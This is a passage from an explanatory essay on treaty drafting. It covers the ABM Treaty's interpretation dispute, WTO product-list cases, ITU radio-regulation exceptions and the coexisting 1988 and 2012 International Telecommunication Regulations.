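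The treaty is also not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* counts 179 ratifications, 35 of them from that group. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. On-site inspections, which could help settle the question about Lop Nur, can begin only after entry into force. Until then, signatories have a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the five powers said in 2016 that a nuclear explosion would violate this duty. The United States has since declared that it will not seek ratification and could argue that this ended its duty, though it has not withdrawn its signature.

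The position had changed little by late 2026. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that DiNanno told senators in March that the government had made no decision on a testing programme. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that in November the three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks.

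### A clause for weapons nobody had built

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to provide for new technology in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the defences each could build against the other's long-range missiles. Article II defines an ABM system by function, as a system "to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and then adds a list, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The delegations also initialled a set of agreed statements, including Statement D, which covers systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers used instead of interceptor missiles. If the parties created such systems, "specific limitations" on them would be subject to discussion and to agreement by amendment.

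In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. Until 1985 the US government had read the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as forbidding it to develop or test such weapons. That October Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, concluded that the treaty did not forbid this, and the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced the new reading on television. It soon became known as the "broad" interpretation, and the older reading, which prohibits more, as the "narrow" one.

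| Clause | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Article II: a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" three components | The function defines the term. "Currently" introduces the components of 1972 as examples. | The list completes the definition, so the term covers only the technology of 1972. |
| Article III: no deployment except of listed components at permitted sites | A laser is not a listed component, so neither side may deploy one. | The article regulates only missiles, launchers and radars. |
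| Article V: no development, testing or deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms | A party may not develop or test a laser in space. | The article does not apply to lasers. |
| Agreed Statement D: limits on systems "created in the future" are subject to discussion | The parties may create fixed, land-based lasers but may not deploy them without an amendment. | This is the only rule on new technology. It assumes that the parties may develop and test it anywhere. |

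The best argument for the broad reading is that Statement D looks unnecessary if the treaty already covered lasers. Supporters of the narrow reading could answer that the statement's opening words give its purpose as ensuring that the parties fulfil Article III. That article permits a few fixed sites, and without Statement D someone might have argued that a laser could replace the interceptors there. The statement does not mention Article V. It also refers to "ABM systems" that use other physical principles, which would make no sense if an ABM system could only consist of missiles, launchers and radars. On the text alone, the narrow reading is considerably stronger.

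Sofaer also relied on the secret negotiating record, which he thought showed that the Soviet Union had refused to accept limits on future systems. But Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new reading. So did the Soviet government, although the reading would have freed both countries from those limits.

The Senate objected because the Nixon administration had told senators in 1972 that the ban on space-based systems applied to lasers. Senator James Buckley had given that as a reason to vote against the treaty, which the Senate approved 88 to 2. In March 1987 Sam Nunn, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the records himself and reported that they did not support Sofaer. He also saw a constitutional problem, because a president who can reinterpret a treaty after the Senate has approved it can change what the Senate approved. Congress then restricted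 missile defence funding to tests that fitted the narrow reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it attached a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time.

The Reagan administration maintained that its broad reading was legally correct but kept its programme within the narrow one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. A few more words in Article II, such as "whatever its components", would have made the broad reading very hard to defend.

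### Product lists that the market overtook

Trade negotiators use lists more than anyone else, because a government that opens its market wants to specify which products and services it is opening. Three disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) show how new products or new ways of selling can make it unclear what the entries on a list cover.

In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with many online betting companies, complained that American law shut them out. The United States had opened its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)", and argued that "sporting" included gambling. Some English dictionaries include that meaning. In 2005 the Appellate Body, then the WTO's appeal tribunal, found that dictionaries could not settle the question. It turned to the classification negotiators had used to prepare their lists, which followed a United Nations product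 code. In that code, gambling has its own number under "other recreational services", separate from sporting services. The United States had copied the headings without the numbers, and so had opened a market it says it never meant to open. In 2007 it began the procedure to withdraw the commitment.

*China–Publications and Audiovisual Products* concerned online music, a newer way of delivering an old product. When China joined the WTO in December 2001, it agreed to let foreign companies take part in "sound recording distribution services". It later barred them from distributing music online, arguing that this was a different service and that its commitment covered only physical goods such as discs and tapes. The Appellate Body ruled in 2009 that "sound recording" and "distribution" both extend to recordings delivered over the internet.

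*EC–IT Products* was a dispute about machines that do several jobs. Under the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, the European Communities had promised duty-free entry for listed computer equipment, including printers and other input or output units, and for fax machines. Ten years later an office machine could print, scan, copy and fax. European customs officers charged 6% on many such machines if they copied more than 12 pages a minute, because they classified them as photocopiers. They also charged about 14% on some flat screens that could show video as well as computer output, and on set-top boxes that could record. The European Communities argued that new products required new negotiations. A WTO panel disagreed in 2010, finding that an extra function did not by itself remove a product from the list. It compared each product's features with the wording of the duty-free entries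 and found that at least some of the machines, screens and boxes still fell within them.

### Words whose meaning moves with time

The Appellate Body gave three reasons for its ruling on online music. First, the terms "sound recording" and "distribution" are "sufficiently generic that what they apply to may change over time". Second, WTO members had accepted their commitments for an indefinite period. Third, if a tribunal read each commitment by what its words meant when the member joined, members that joined at different times could have different duties under the same wording.

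The International Court of Justice had reasoned similarly a few months earlier. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica the right to navigate a Nicaraguan river *con objetos de comercio*, for purposes of commerce. The two countries disagreed about whether this included carrying tourists, and the Court held that it did. The Court presumes that parties intended a term's meaning to evolve if the term is generic, they must have known its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty is of very long or unlimited duration. Lawyers call this evolutionary interpretation. In theory it follows the parties' agreement rather than replacing it, because it rests on their presumed intent.

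Critics object that reading a treaty's terms in their current sense binds states to things they never accepted. A government that opened its market to companies selling discs may learn years later that it also opened the market for downloads, which may affect its industry and its censors differently. China made a version of this objection to the Appellate Body, arguing that members open their service markets step by step through negotiation, and that a tribunal in doubt should choose the reading that burdens the state less. The Appellate Body replied that the ordinary methods of interpretation had left no such doubt. In the river case, Judge Skotnikov and Judge *ad hoc* Guillaume accepted the result but doubted that the parties of 1858 had intended the meaning of their terms to change. They preferred to rely on Costa Rican tour boats' years of using the river. Their approach stays closer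 to what the states consented to, but it cannot settle a dispute about a technology too new for any practice to exist.

The objection is weakest when only the means of delivery has changed. A buyer of music gets the same recording on a disc or online, and the panel in China's case found that companies were already selling music online before China joined, so China could hardly claim surprise. The objection is stronger when a new technology brings risks that nobody considered when the treaty was made. A state that wants to avoid the presumption can write that a term has the meaning it had on the date of signature. If it wants the term to cover later technology, it can add "by any means, including means developed later". If the treaty doesn't specify, a tribunal has to decide which meaning applies.

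### Testing a definition before signature

A drafter can find many of these problems by testing the definition on borderline cases. Each delegation separately writes down whether the text covers a given case, and the delegations then compare answers. For a nuclear test ban, the cases would include a hydronuclear experiment, a subcritical one and a laser that compresses fusion fuel. India's proposal would have failed on the laser. For the ABM Treaty, asking about a laser in space and putting the answer in the main text could have prevented the quarrel of 1985. If the answers agree, the parties should record them in an annex that has the same force as the treaty. If the answers differ, the parties at least know what disagreements an open term would leave unresolved. The nuclear powers spent much of 1994 and 1995 trying and failing to agree on a list of "activities not prohibited", so some of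 them knew which activities the word "explosion" left unsettled.

The text should specify who may update a number or a list, and by what vote. Parties to the test-ban treaty can amend it only if a majority votes for the change and none votes against, so one state can block it. The participants in the Information Technology Agreement update their product list by consensus, and they took until 2015, 19 years after the original, to complete a major expansion. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances works faster. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both developed and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls, and the change binds all parties. States will accept such a vote more readily if it covers only a narrow technical figure. Given what happened with the 150-kiloton limit, the text should also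 specify how to measure the quantity. It should also state whether the old number stays in force while the parties argue about a new one.

The last check is to compare the language versions, preferably by having a different lawyer apply each one to the same borderline cases. In *US–Gambling* the panel noted that the French and Spanish words for "sporting" do not normally include betting. A translator could have told the American negotiators this before they signed. Article V of the ABM Treaty forbids a party to "develop" certain systems in English but to "create" them (*sozdavat'*) in Russian, and the Russian version of Statement D uses a form of the same word for systems "created in the future". A Russian reader could see at once that the two clauses had to fit together, but an American who read only the English could treat "develop" and "create" as separate ideas.

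## Allowing national differences inside the treaty

If one government still intends to keep a rule that the draft forbids, the negotiators can write an exception into the treaty. One example is No. 22.5CA, the consent clause behind the US satellite power rules. The Radio Regulations and the ITU Constitution contain several others. These exceptions differ mainly in whether they burden the state that uses them, its own radio users or its neighbours.

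### Country footnotes

Article 5 of the Radio Regulations contains a table that divides the spectrum into bands and lists which services, such as broadcasting or amateur radio, may use each band in each of three world regions. A country that needs different rules can ask a World Radiocommunication Conference to include its name in a footnote, which has the same legal force as the table.

Footnote 5.280 opens the band from 433.05 to 434.79 MHz to industrial, scientific and medical equipment in Germany, Austria, Liechtenstein, Portugal, Switzerland and six states of the former Yugoslavia. Such equipment uses radio energy for purposes such as heating. Elsewhere in Region 1, which includes Europe and Africa, it needs special authorisation and the agreement of other governments whose radio services it might affect. It needs neither in the named countries, but their own radio services in the band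 must accept harmful interference from it. The footnote obliges a radio amateur in Basel, but not one across the border in France, to tolerate interference from a factory's heater.

Footnotes can also settle a disagreement over a new use. At the 2023 conference, Region 1 opened 6425 to 7125 MHz to future mobile broadband, while the Asia-Pacific region as a whole accepted only the top 100 MHz. Some countries in Asia-Pacific and the Americas used footnotes to open the whole range, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 3 WRC 23*, so they did not have to persuade their regions first.

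Every footnote makes the table harder to use, so under the ITU's Resolution 26, footnotes should be clear, concise and directly about frequency allocation. Each conference also has a standing agenda item for removing footnotes. Governments review their own and ask the conference to delete those they no longer need, according to the European proposals in ITU's *Proposals for the work of the conference*. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT) supports these deletions but is wary of countries adding their names to existing footnotes during a conference, which leaves a neighbour less than four weeks to work out the effect on its own stations.

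Removing old footnotes depends on governments volunteering to give them up, and a government that no longer needs its footnote loses little by keeping it. A drafter who copies this approach should therefore give each footnote an expiry date.

### Operating outside the table

A government that cannot get a footnote, or does not want to wait for a conference, can license a station to operate outside the table under No. 4.4. The express condition is that the station "shall not cause harmful interference to, and shall not claim protection from" stations that follow the rules.

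The Radio Regulations Board, the elected panel that applies the Regulations between conferences, has added some steps. The government must first determine that the station will not cause harmful interference and decide how it would stop any interference that occurred. It then confirms both points to the Radiocommunication Bureau, the ITU's technical office, which records the frequency for information only and does not examine it.

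The Board told the ITU's 2023 conference that 488 satellite networks and systems had frequencies registered under No. 4.4 by that June. Some were student satellites or spacecraft around other planets, which cause little trouble. The Board was more concerned about commercial operators, which had often used No. 4.4 to fly a prototype while waiting for a conference to open the band. A growing number were starting to sell a service without asking for a decision. An operator with thousands of satellites can hardly show in advance that none of them will interfere. The Board asked the conference for stricter rules and for a statement discouraging long-term commercial use unless a new allocation was already under study.

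In April 2026 the FCC used No. 4.4 to let AST SpaceMobile, which is building a satellite constellation, control its satellites through five narrow channels between 430 and 440 MHz, a band that radio amateurs use. One of the channels, at 434.1 MHz, lies inside the range of footnote 5.280. *FCC Approves Limited Emergency Use of 70 cm Band by AST SpaceMobile* (2026), from the American amateur radio association ARRL, reports that the permission applies only in emergencies, when no other spectrum is available, and for at most 24 hours each time. It also applies only outside the United States, and each country that hosts one of the five ground stations must give its own approval. The FCC had received more than 2,500 comments. ARRL accepts that the limits make interference less likely, but the International Amateur Radio Union still objected that the company should have used bands already allocated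 to satellite control.

An operator that relies on No. 4.4 gives up protection from interference. That is a serious risk in a band full of powerful transmitters, but a much smaller one where the lawful users are amateurs.

### The military exemption

Article 48 of the ITU Constitution is much broader. Under No. 202, member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Nos. 203 and 204 partly limit this freedom. Military stations must "so far as possible" follow the rules on distress calls, harmful interference and choice of frequency, and must generally follow the ordinary rules when they carry public traffic.

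The recent argument began with the ITU's frequency register. Registration gives a satellite network international protection, which a state can lose if it does not bring the frequency into use on time. ITU's *Report from the Radio Regulations Board* (2022) describes complaints that some governments invoked Article 48 only after the Bureau had begun checking whether their frequencies were in use, and that some invoked it for stations that were not military. The 2015 conference had concluded that neither the Bureau nor the Board could demand information once a state had invoked the article. A government could therefore keep an unused frequency without having to show that it was in use.

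The Board asked the ITU's 2022 plenipotentiary conference, which can set policy for the whole organisation, to confirm that Article 48 covers only frequencies in exclusively military use. The resulting compromise, ITU's *Resolution 216 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2023), requires a state to invoke the article explicitly, use the frequency for military stations, and withdraw the claim when that use ends. The Bureau may question a doubtful claim if it gives its reasons, and the Board may then decide that the ordinary rules apply. When a frequency has both military and non-military uses, the resolution applies the ordinary rules to any non-military use, but only invites governments to consider separate frequencies. A state may withhold information that would harm its defence. It may also appeal to the next radio conference, and the appeal suspends the Board's decision for up to about four years.

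The resolution called for a report on its implementation to the next plenipotentiary conference, which met in Doha in November 2026. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) does not include Article 48 in its list of the conference's main outcomes, which range from artificial intelligence to radio spectrum for lunar exploration.

Jamming shows the stakes more clearly. *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) cites an estimate that false GPS signals in civil aviation rose by 500% between January and August 2024, and says that ITU rules largely exclude military use of the spectrum. The claim about ITU rules describes enforcement fairly but overstates the legal exemption, because No. 203 still applies to military stations and Article 45 of the Constitution forbids harmful interference by all stations,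 "whatever their purpose".

In July 2025 Russia made the bolder argument to the Board that European countries which use satellites for both civil and military purposes, notably to support Ukraine, had forfeited the right to protest if Russia jammed those satellites (de Selding, *Russia to international regulators*). At its meeting that month the Board found that Russia was deliberately disrupting satellite navigation around the Baltic to protect its own infrastructure. It stated that a war between two countries does not release them from their duties to others (ITU, *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*). In 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were still reporting interference.

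After talks with Jordan and Egypt in the same month, Israel agreed to transmit such signals only against an imminent and verifiable threat to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes. By the Board's next meeting, nobody had reported further interference.

### Declarations in the Final Acts

Delegates at a radio conference adopt its changes by signing the Final Acts, to which governments may attach declarations. Under a clause in the 2023 Final Acts, reprinted in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, no member has to observe a provision towards a state that has reserved its position on it. For example, if Northland reserves the right to exceed a power limit at the border, Southland may exceed the same limit towards Northland. This prospect deters Northland less if Southland has nothing to transmit, or if Southland's stronger signal would also reach another country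 that it still has to protect.

Many declarations do not name a specific provision. Governments routinely reserve the right to take whatever measures they consider necessary if other states break the rules or harm them by making reservations. A government gives up almost nothing by making such a statement, and its neighbours cannot tell from the statement which rule the government might set aside.

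### Notifying differences in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, adopts standards on matters from runway markings to pilot licences. A state can depart from most of them without permission, but Article 38 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires it to notify ICAO immediately of the difference if it finds a standard impracticable or considers a different national rule necessary. If ICAO amends a standard and a state does not change its rules to match, the state has 60 days to give notice.

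Other states can later refuse entry to an aircraft or pilot that falls short of an international standard. The shortfall must be recorded on the certificate, and the holder then needs permission from each foreign country it enters (Articles 39 and 40). A non-standard runway marking does not trigger this requirement, but visiting pilots need to know about it.

A state has to find its differences before it can notify them. ICAO has some 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and national rules can differ from them in ways that are easy to miss. ICAO warns in training slides (2017) that defining one term differently may create a difference from any standard that uses the term.

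ICAO's audits found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and notifying differences, according to an undated text reproduced by GlobalSpec. This may have improved since then. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024), a set of slides on the safety audits, reports that 188 of ICAO's 193 members (about 97%) have notified differences through an electronic system in use since 2011. But a state can be among the 188 without having found all its differences, and neither figure shows what share of the real differences states report to ICAO. If a state has filed nothing on a standard, an airline cannot tell whether the state complies or has never checked.

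### Reservations and the treaty's purpose

A state can make a reservation even when the treaty provides no exception. Article 19 of the Vienna Convention allows this unless the treaty prohibits the reservation, the treaty permits only specified reservations that don't include it, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

The compatibility test comes from the International Court of Justice's 1951 opinion on the Genocide Convention. Under the older practice, a reservation usually needed the consent of every party, so one objector could keep a state out. The Court wanted wide participation in the Convention without sacrificing its purpose.

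Suppose Northland joins the distress-frequency treaty with a reservation for one old station that is far from any border or flight path and will close within two years. That reservation is probably compatible with the treaty. A reservation for any farm data link that Northland's regulator chooses to license is not compatible, because one of those links could drown out a distress call. A reservation that makes the treaty "subject to national law" is even worse, because Southland cannot tell what Northland has promised.

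Each party usually applies the test itself, without a court, and decides whether to object. Under Article 20, a party that stays silent for 12 months normally counts as having accepted the reservation. An objection often changes little because, unless the objector says otherwise, the treaty stays in force between the two states except for the disputed part. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and the Montreal Protocol avoid the problem by forbidding reservations to their main provisions. A treaty can also let states choose between fixed options, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does for how they cover private companies.

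### When an exception is worth having

The argument for flexibility is that a state with one national rule that conflicts with the treaty will otherwise stay out, or join and quietly violate it. The argument against it is that governments accept a limit largely because others accept it too, and every exception weakens that reason. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) combines both arguments in a model of trade agreements. In the model, governments facing unpredictable pressure at home do better with an escape clause, but only if using it carries a penalty. Without one, they use the clause whenever compliance is inconvenient, and if the penalty is too high, they never use it.

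The evidence from telecommunications fits this reasoning but cannot prove it, because nobody knows how many states would have left the ITU without Article 48. Drafters can still ask whether a national difference is public, limited, and subject to review, and whether it harms other countries.

| Device | Public | Bounded | Reviewed | Harmless to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country footnote | Yes | By country and band, usually not by time | At adoption; later only if the named state asks | Usually, because neighbours can object first |
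| No. 4.4 | Yes, in the register | By a promise not to interfere | Not before use begins | Uncertain for large constellations |
| Article 48 | In part | To military stations | By the Board, subject to a long appeal | Only "so far as possible" |
| Article 38 notice | If the state files it | To the standard it names | Audits check the filing system | Depends on the standard |
| Reservation | Yes | If it names a provision | By parties that choose to object | Depends on the treaty |

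Harm to people in other countries should weigh most in judging a national exception. Footnote 5.280 has no expiry date, but the harm falls mainly on radio users in the countries that asked for it, and they can complain to their own governments. A pilot over Latvia who loses satellite navigation has no such remedy against Russia. Military exceptions can rarely be fully public, so they need tighter limits on the other points. Israel's 15-minute limit is a better model than "entire freedom" because Jordan can time a signal without learning anything about the transmitter.

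## Deciding which treaty prevails when two apply

Two of a government's treaties may require different things. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention sets out the basic rules for such conflicts. Suppose states A, B and C agree by treaty to keep transmitters near their borders below 10 watts. Ten years later A and B, without C, conclude a second treaty that requires each to run flood-warning transmitters of at least 50 watts near its borders.

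| Pair | Treaties they share | Which text governs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both | The newer one. The older one applies only where it is compatible. |
| A and C | The older one | The older one |
| B and C | The older one | The older one |

At a point where all three borders meet, A has promised B a transmitter of 50 watts and promised C one of less than 10 watts. Article 30 doesn't release A from either promise, so A must break one and is responsible to the state whose treaty it breaks. The International Law Commission examined such cases in its 2006 report on the fragmentation of international law, prepared by a study group under the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi. The report concluded that no general rule decides which of the two treaties A should perform.

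If C joined the second treaty, that treaty would prevail among all three. The parties can also reverse the order by stating in the later treaty that it is subject to the earlier one, which then prevails (Article 30(2)).

Article 30 covers only treaties on "the same subject matter". In the study group's view, two treaties share a subject if performing one affects the performance of the other, so a government could not escape the article by labelling one treaty "trade" and the other "environment". But the group thought the treaties' dates a poor guide to which one prevails when they come from different fields, since states that negotiate a trade agreement rarely mean to repeal an environmental one. In that situation it advised states to look for a way of performing both.

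### Side agreements and specific rules

Under Article 41, a few parties may change a treaty among themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty neither allows nor prohibits the change, they may make it only if it leaves the other parties' rights and duties intact and does not alter a provision that the treaty's purpose depends on. They must also notify the other parties. A and B would fail this test because their flood-warning signals would reach C.

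The test is easiest to pass when a treaty works like a set of separate deals between pairs of countries. For example, two countries can usually agree to charge each other lower postal rates without hurting a third. But parties to a nuclear test ban can't exempt each other from it, because the other parties accepted the ban on the understanding that everyone would stop testing.

Lawyers also prefer the more specific rule to the more general one, because they think it better reflects what the parties intended. A rule on aircraft distress beacons would therefore prevail over a rule on radio stations in general. The Vienna Convention doesn't include this preference, and people can disagree about which rule is more specific. When Ireland complained in 2001 about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the dispute fell under the worldwide law of the sea, a regional treaty on pollution in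 the north-east Atlantic, and European Community law. A lawyer could have called any of them the most specific. The study group added that a specific rule cannot override a peremptory norm and might not displace a general rule that protects individuals or other third parties.

### The telecommunication regulations of 1988 and 2012

Two versions of the ITU's International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) have been in force at the same time since 2015. The ITRs set general principles for telephone and data services between countries. Governments agreed on the older version in Melbourne in 1988, when many operators were state monopolies. It includes a system of "accounting rates" for dividing the revenue from international calls.

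In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to replace it. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the new text, 89 signed at the conference. The 55 that did not included the United States, Japan, India and most of Europe. They had several objections:

- New articles on network security and on unsolicited bulk messages (spam) might give governments a pretext for controlling what people send.
- A resolution attached to the treaty declared that "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance". The objectors wanted companies, engineers and civil society to keep their part in running the Internet.
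- The preamble recognised a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. Delegates had expected to work by consensus, but this text passed by 77 votes to 33.

Supporters could reply that Article 1 excludes "the content-related aspects of telecommunications", that the resolution is not binding, and that under the spam article states only "should endeavour" to act. They had the better case on the wording alone. But a spam filter often has to examine a message's content, and the objectors also had reason to worry about how governments would later apply such loose terms.

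Signing the 2012 revision in Dubai had more legal effect than signing a treaty usually does. Under the ITU Constitution, a state that signs a revision normally applies it provisionally once it enters into force, and is treated as having consented to it if it announces no decision within 36 months. Other states have joined the 2012 version since, but some ITU members are still bound by the earlier one.

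As the table shows, the newer text governs between Russia and the United Arab Emirates because both signed it in 2012. Germany did not sign the newer text, so the 1988 text governs its relations with Russia and the United States. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but the result is the same because a treaty does not bind a state that never accepted it.

### What trouble the two versions caused

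Three ITU expert groups have held sixteen meetings on the ITRs since 2017. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) describes the disagreement in the latest group. Some members saw no practical problem with two versions because the Vienna Convention determines which one applies. Others said that having two versions hindered the treaty's functioning and hurt the ITU's image, and they wanted one text for everyone, as with the Radio Regulations. The report contains no example of a service failure or dispute caused by two countries being bound by different versions.

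The evidence from operators is mixed. European governments surveyed companies in their region and found none that used the ITRs and none for which the two versions had caused trouble. A group of post-Soviet states found that operators in its region do apply the ITRs, sometimes by naming them in contracts. Each result suits the position of the governments that collected it.

*Overall considerations and detailed analysis* (Hill, 2024), a paper for the same expert group, argues that surveys of this kind are bound to find that the ITRs are little used, because the treaty binds states and a private operator has no reason to know that a national rule it follows came from the ITRs. Richard Hill, who has also written a legal commentary on the 2012 text, thinks that nearly all international Internet traffic depends on the provision that lets states allow "special arrangements" between operators (Article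 9 of the 1988 version and Article 13 of the 2012 version). Operators can then agree their own terms instead of using accounting rates.

If Hill is right about that provision, it also helps explain why the split has done so little harm. A contract between a German and an Emirati operator is lawful under both texts. Under most of the 2012 additions, such as the articles on spam and on access for people with disabilities, a government promises to make an effort at home, which it can do whether or not its neighbour has promised the same. The comparison with the Radio Regulations therefore supports the members who saw no problem. Two different frequency tables would put an aircraft beacon and a television station on the same channel on either side of a border. Having two versions of the ITRs mostly means that some governments have made a few more promises than others.

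Hill asks why countries that consider the ITRs useless haven't left the 1988 version. One reason may be that staying places almost no burden on them. Leaving would also be awkward, because the ITU Constitution lists the ITRs among the organisation's binding instruments.

### The same ground in trade agreements

Some members told the expert group that trade agreements now overlap or may conflict with the ITU's work. Hill reports that developed countries opposed detailed binding rules on international mobile roaming in the ITU but accepted them in the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement. Several also proposed rules on spam and security in the WTO's electronic commerce talks, and the drafts were far more detailed than the articles these countries had refused in Dubai. Hill considers it odd to use trade talks to override agreements made in a more expert agency. A government might answer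 that trade negotiations let it choose its partners and exchange a concession on spam for one on another issue.

Two treaties can cover the same subject without conflicting, as one of Hill's own examples shows. He read a footnote in a leaked WTO draft as allowing spam sent directly to a device's Internet address. A state bound by both that text and the 2012 ITRs could comply with both by restricting such messages. If the WTO text required the state to let the messages through, its two duties could conflict. The later treaty would then have a claim to prevail between states that had joined both, but in the study group's view its date would matter less because the treaties come from different fields. Other members of the expert group saw no need for the ITU to coordinate more closely with the WTO.

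### What happened in Doha

The expert group could not agree on what to do next. Members suggested suspending the discussion (either outright or until there was consensus), convening a fourth group, or holding a new world conference to revise or abolish the ITRs. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), an organisation of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, wanted the conference and proposed holding it alongside an ITU assembly in 2028. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) reports that Belarus, Tajikistan and the Russian companies MegaFon and Rostelecom also contributed proposals to the group's last meeting, in January.

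In a statement annexed to the group's report, the RCC argues that parties that want to revise the treaty are entitled to do so without the rest. It also complains that some countries block new rules in the ITU while making regional technology treaties that are closed to others. The legal argument is partly right, because willing states can make a new text for themselves while the others remain under the old one. But the ITU can hold a world conference only if the plenipotentiary conference decides to, and the unwilling states also vote there.

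That conference opened in Doha on 9 November 2026. Two days earlier, a group of African states had proposed changes to Resolution 146, which governs the review of the ITRs, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have ended the review. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, opposed new negotiations. Its *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* warns that a world conference could reopen the 2012 dispute.

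The outcome of the dispute over the ITRs was not public when the meeting closed on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 members attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, but that the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how the dispute had ended. Only authorised users could read the provisional Final Acts. IT-Online's list of agreed priorities does not mention the ITRs either.

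### Reading one treaty in the light of another

A government may ask a tribunal to interpret a treaty that binds both sides in light of another that does not. The European Communities tried this in *EC–Biotech*. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that Europe had stopped approving genetically modified crops and foods. WTO rules on food and plant safety generally require a state to base such restrictions on a risk assessment. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on trade in living modified organisms, lets an importing state refuse a product even when the science on its risks is uncertain. Europe wanted the panel to take the Protocol into account when interpreting the WTO rules.

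Europe could not rely on Article 30 because the WTO agreements were the only relevant treaties that bound both sides. Europe had joined the Protocol, but Argentina and Canada had only signed it, and the United States had not signed it. Europe relied instead on Article 31(3)(c), which covers other rules "applicable in the relations between the parties".

In 2006 the panel held that "the parties" meant all the WTO's members. Many of them had not joined the Protocol, so the panel had no duty to consider it. The panel reasoned that a state that has declined a treaty should not have that treaty applied to it through the interpretation of another. It accepted that a treaty some WTO members had not joined could still be evidence of a word's ordinary meaning, much as a dictionary is, but it found no need to use the Protocol this way. Europe lost, mainly because it had delayed its approvals without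 good reason and because six of its member states had banned products without a proper risk assessment.

The International Law Commission's study group, which had seen an interim version of the ruling, objected that hardly any treaty would pass the panel's test. The WTO then had about 150 members, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, which cannot join many treaties in their own right. WTO law would become more isolated as membership grew. The study group suggested considering another treaty whenever both states in the dispute have joined it. But the same WTO clause could then mean one thing between Europe and Japan and another between Europe and the United States.

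The consent argument justifies the result in this case. Europe would also have lost the point under the study group's test, because none of the three complainants was a party to the Protocol. The panel expressly left open what it would do if all the disputing states were parties. The criticism is more convincing against the panel's general rule. The International Court of Justice handled incomplete membership better in the strike case, by looking at the conduct of the few states outside the human rights covenants. That method respects consent without requiring every party to one treaty to have joined the other. It would not have helped Europe either, because the United States openly opposed Europe's reading.

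### Clauses that fix the order in advance

Drafters can avoid much of this by stating in the text how the new treaty relates to others. A **priority clause** specifies which treaty prevails in a conflict. Under Article 4 of the ITU Constitution, if a provision of the Constitution is inconsistent with the ITRs or the Radio Regulations, "the Constitution shall prevail". Article 104 of the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992 was more precise. It listed environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, whose trade obligations would prevail over the agreement's own "to the extent of the inconsistency". A government that could meet its environmental duty in several ways had to choose the one that interfered least with the trade agreement.

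A **savings clause** preserves a party's other obligations. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 provides that nothing in it "shall affect other rights, restrictions, obligations and responsibilities of a Party" (Article 39(3)), and the same clause applies to its Second Additional Protocol of 2022. This reassures a government that hasn't checked all its other treaties. But because the clause doesn't list those treaties, other parties cannot tell how much of the new treaty they might override. The Protocol is more specific about personal data. If the sending and receiving states already share a comprehensive data protection agreement that covers police transfers and meets certain conditions, that agreement's terms normally replace most of the Protocol's data rules (Article 14).

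A **disconnection clause** lets some parties, usually members of the European Union, apply their own rules among themselves. The European Convention on Transfrontier Television of 1989 said that members of the European Community "shall not therefore apply the rules arising from this Convention" to each other where a Community rule existed. Article 15 of the cybercrime Protocol is milder. It says EU members "may, in their mutual relations, apply European Union law", and its next paragraph preserves the full application of the Protocol between them and other parties.

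Suppose France, Germany and Japan are parties to the Protocol. A French prosecutor who wants a customer's name from a German service provider can use the EU's own procedure for electronic evidence. To get a name from a Japanese company, the prosecutor uses the Protocol. Japan loses nothing directly, but it has no vote on EU law, which may later move away from the treaty's standard. This matters little for requests between French and German authorities, but it would matter much more in a treaty whose parties depend on each other's restraint, such as a test ban. The Council of Europe's AI convention partly addresses this concern by making its disconnection clause "without prejudice" to the convention's object and purpose.

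### "Without prejudice" and "not subordinate"

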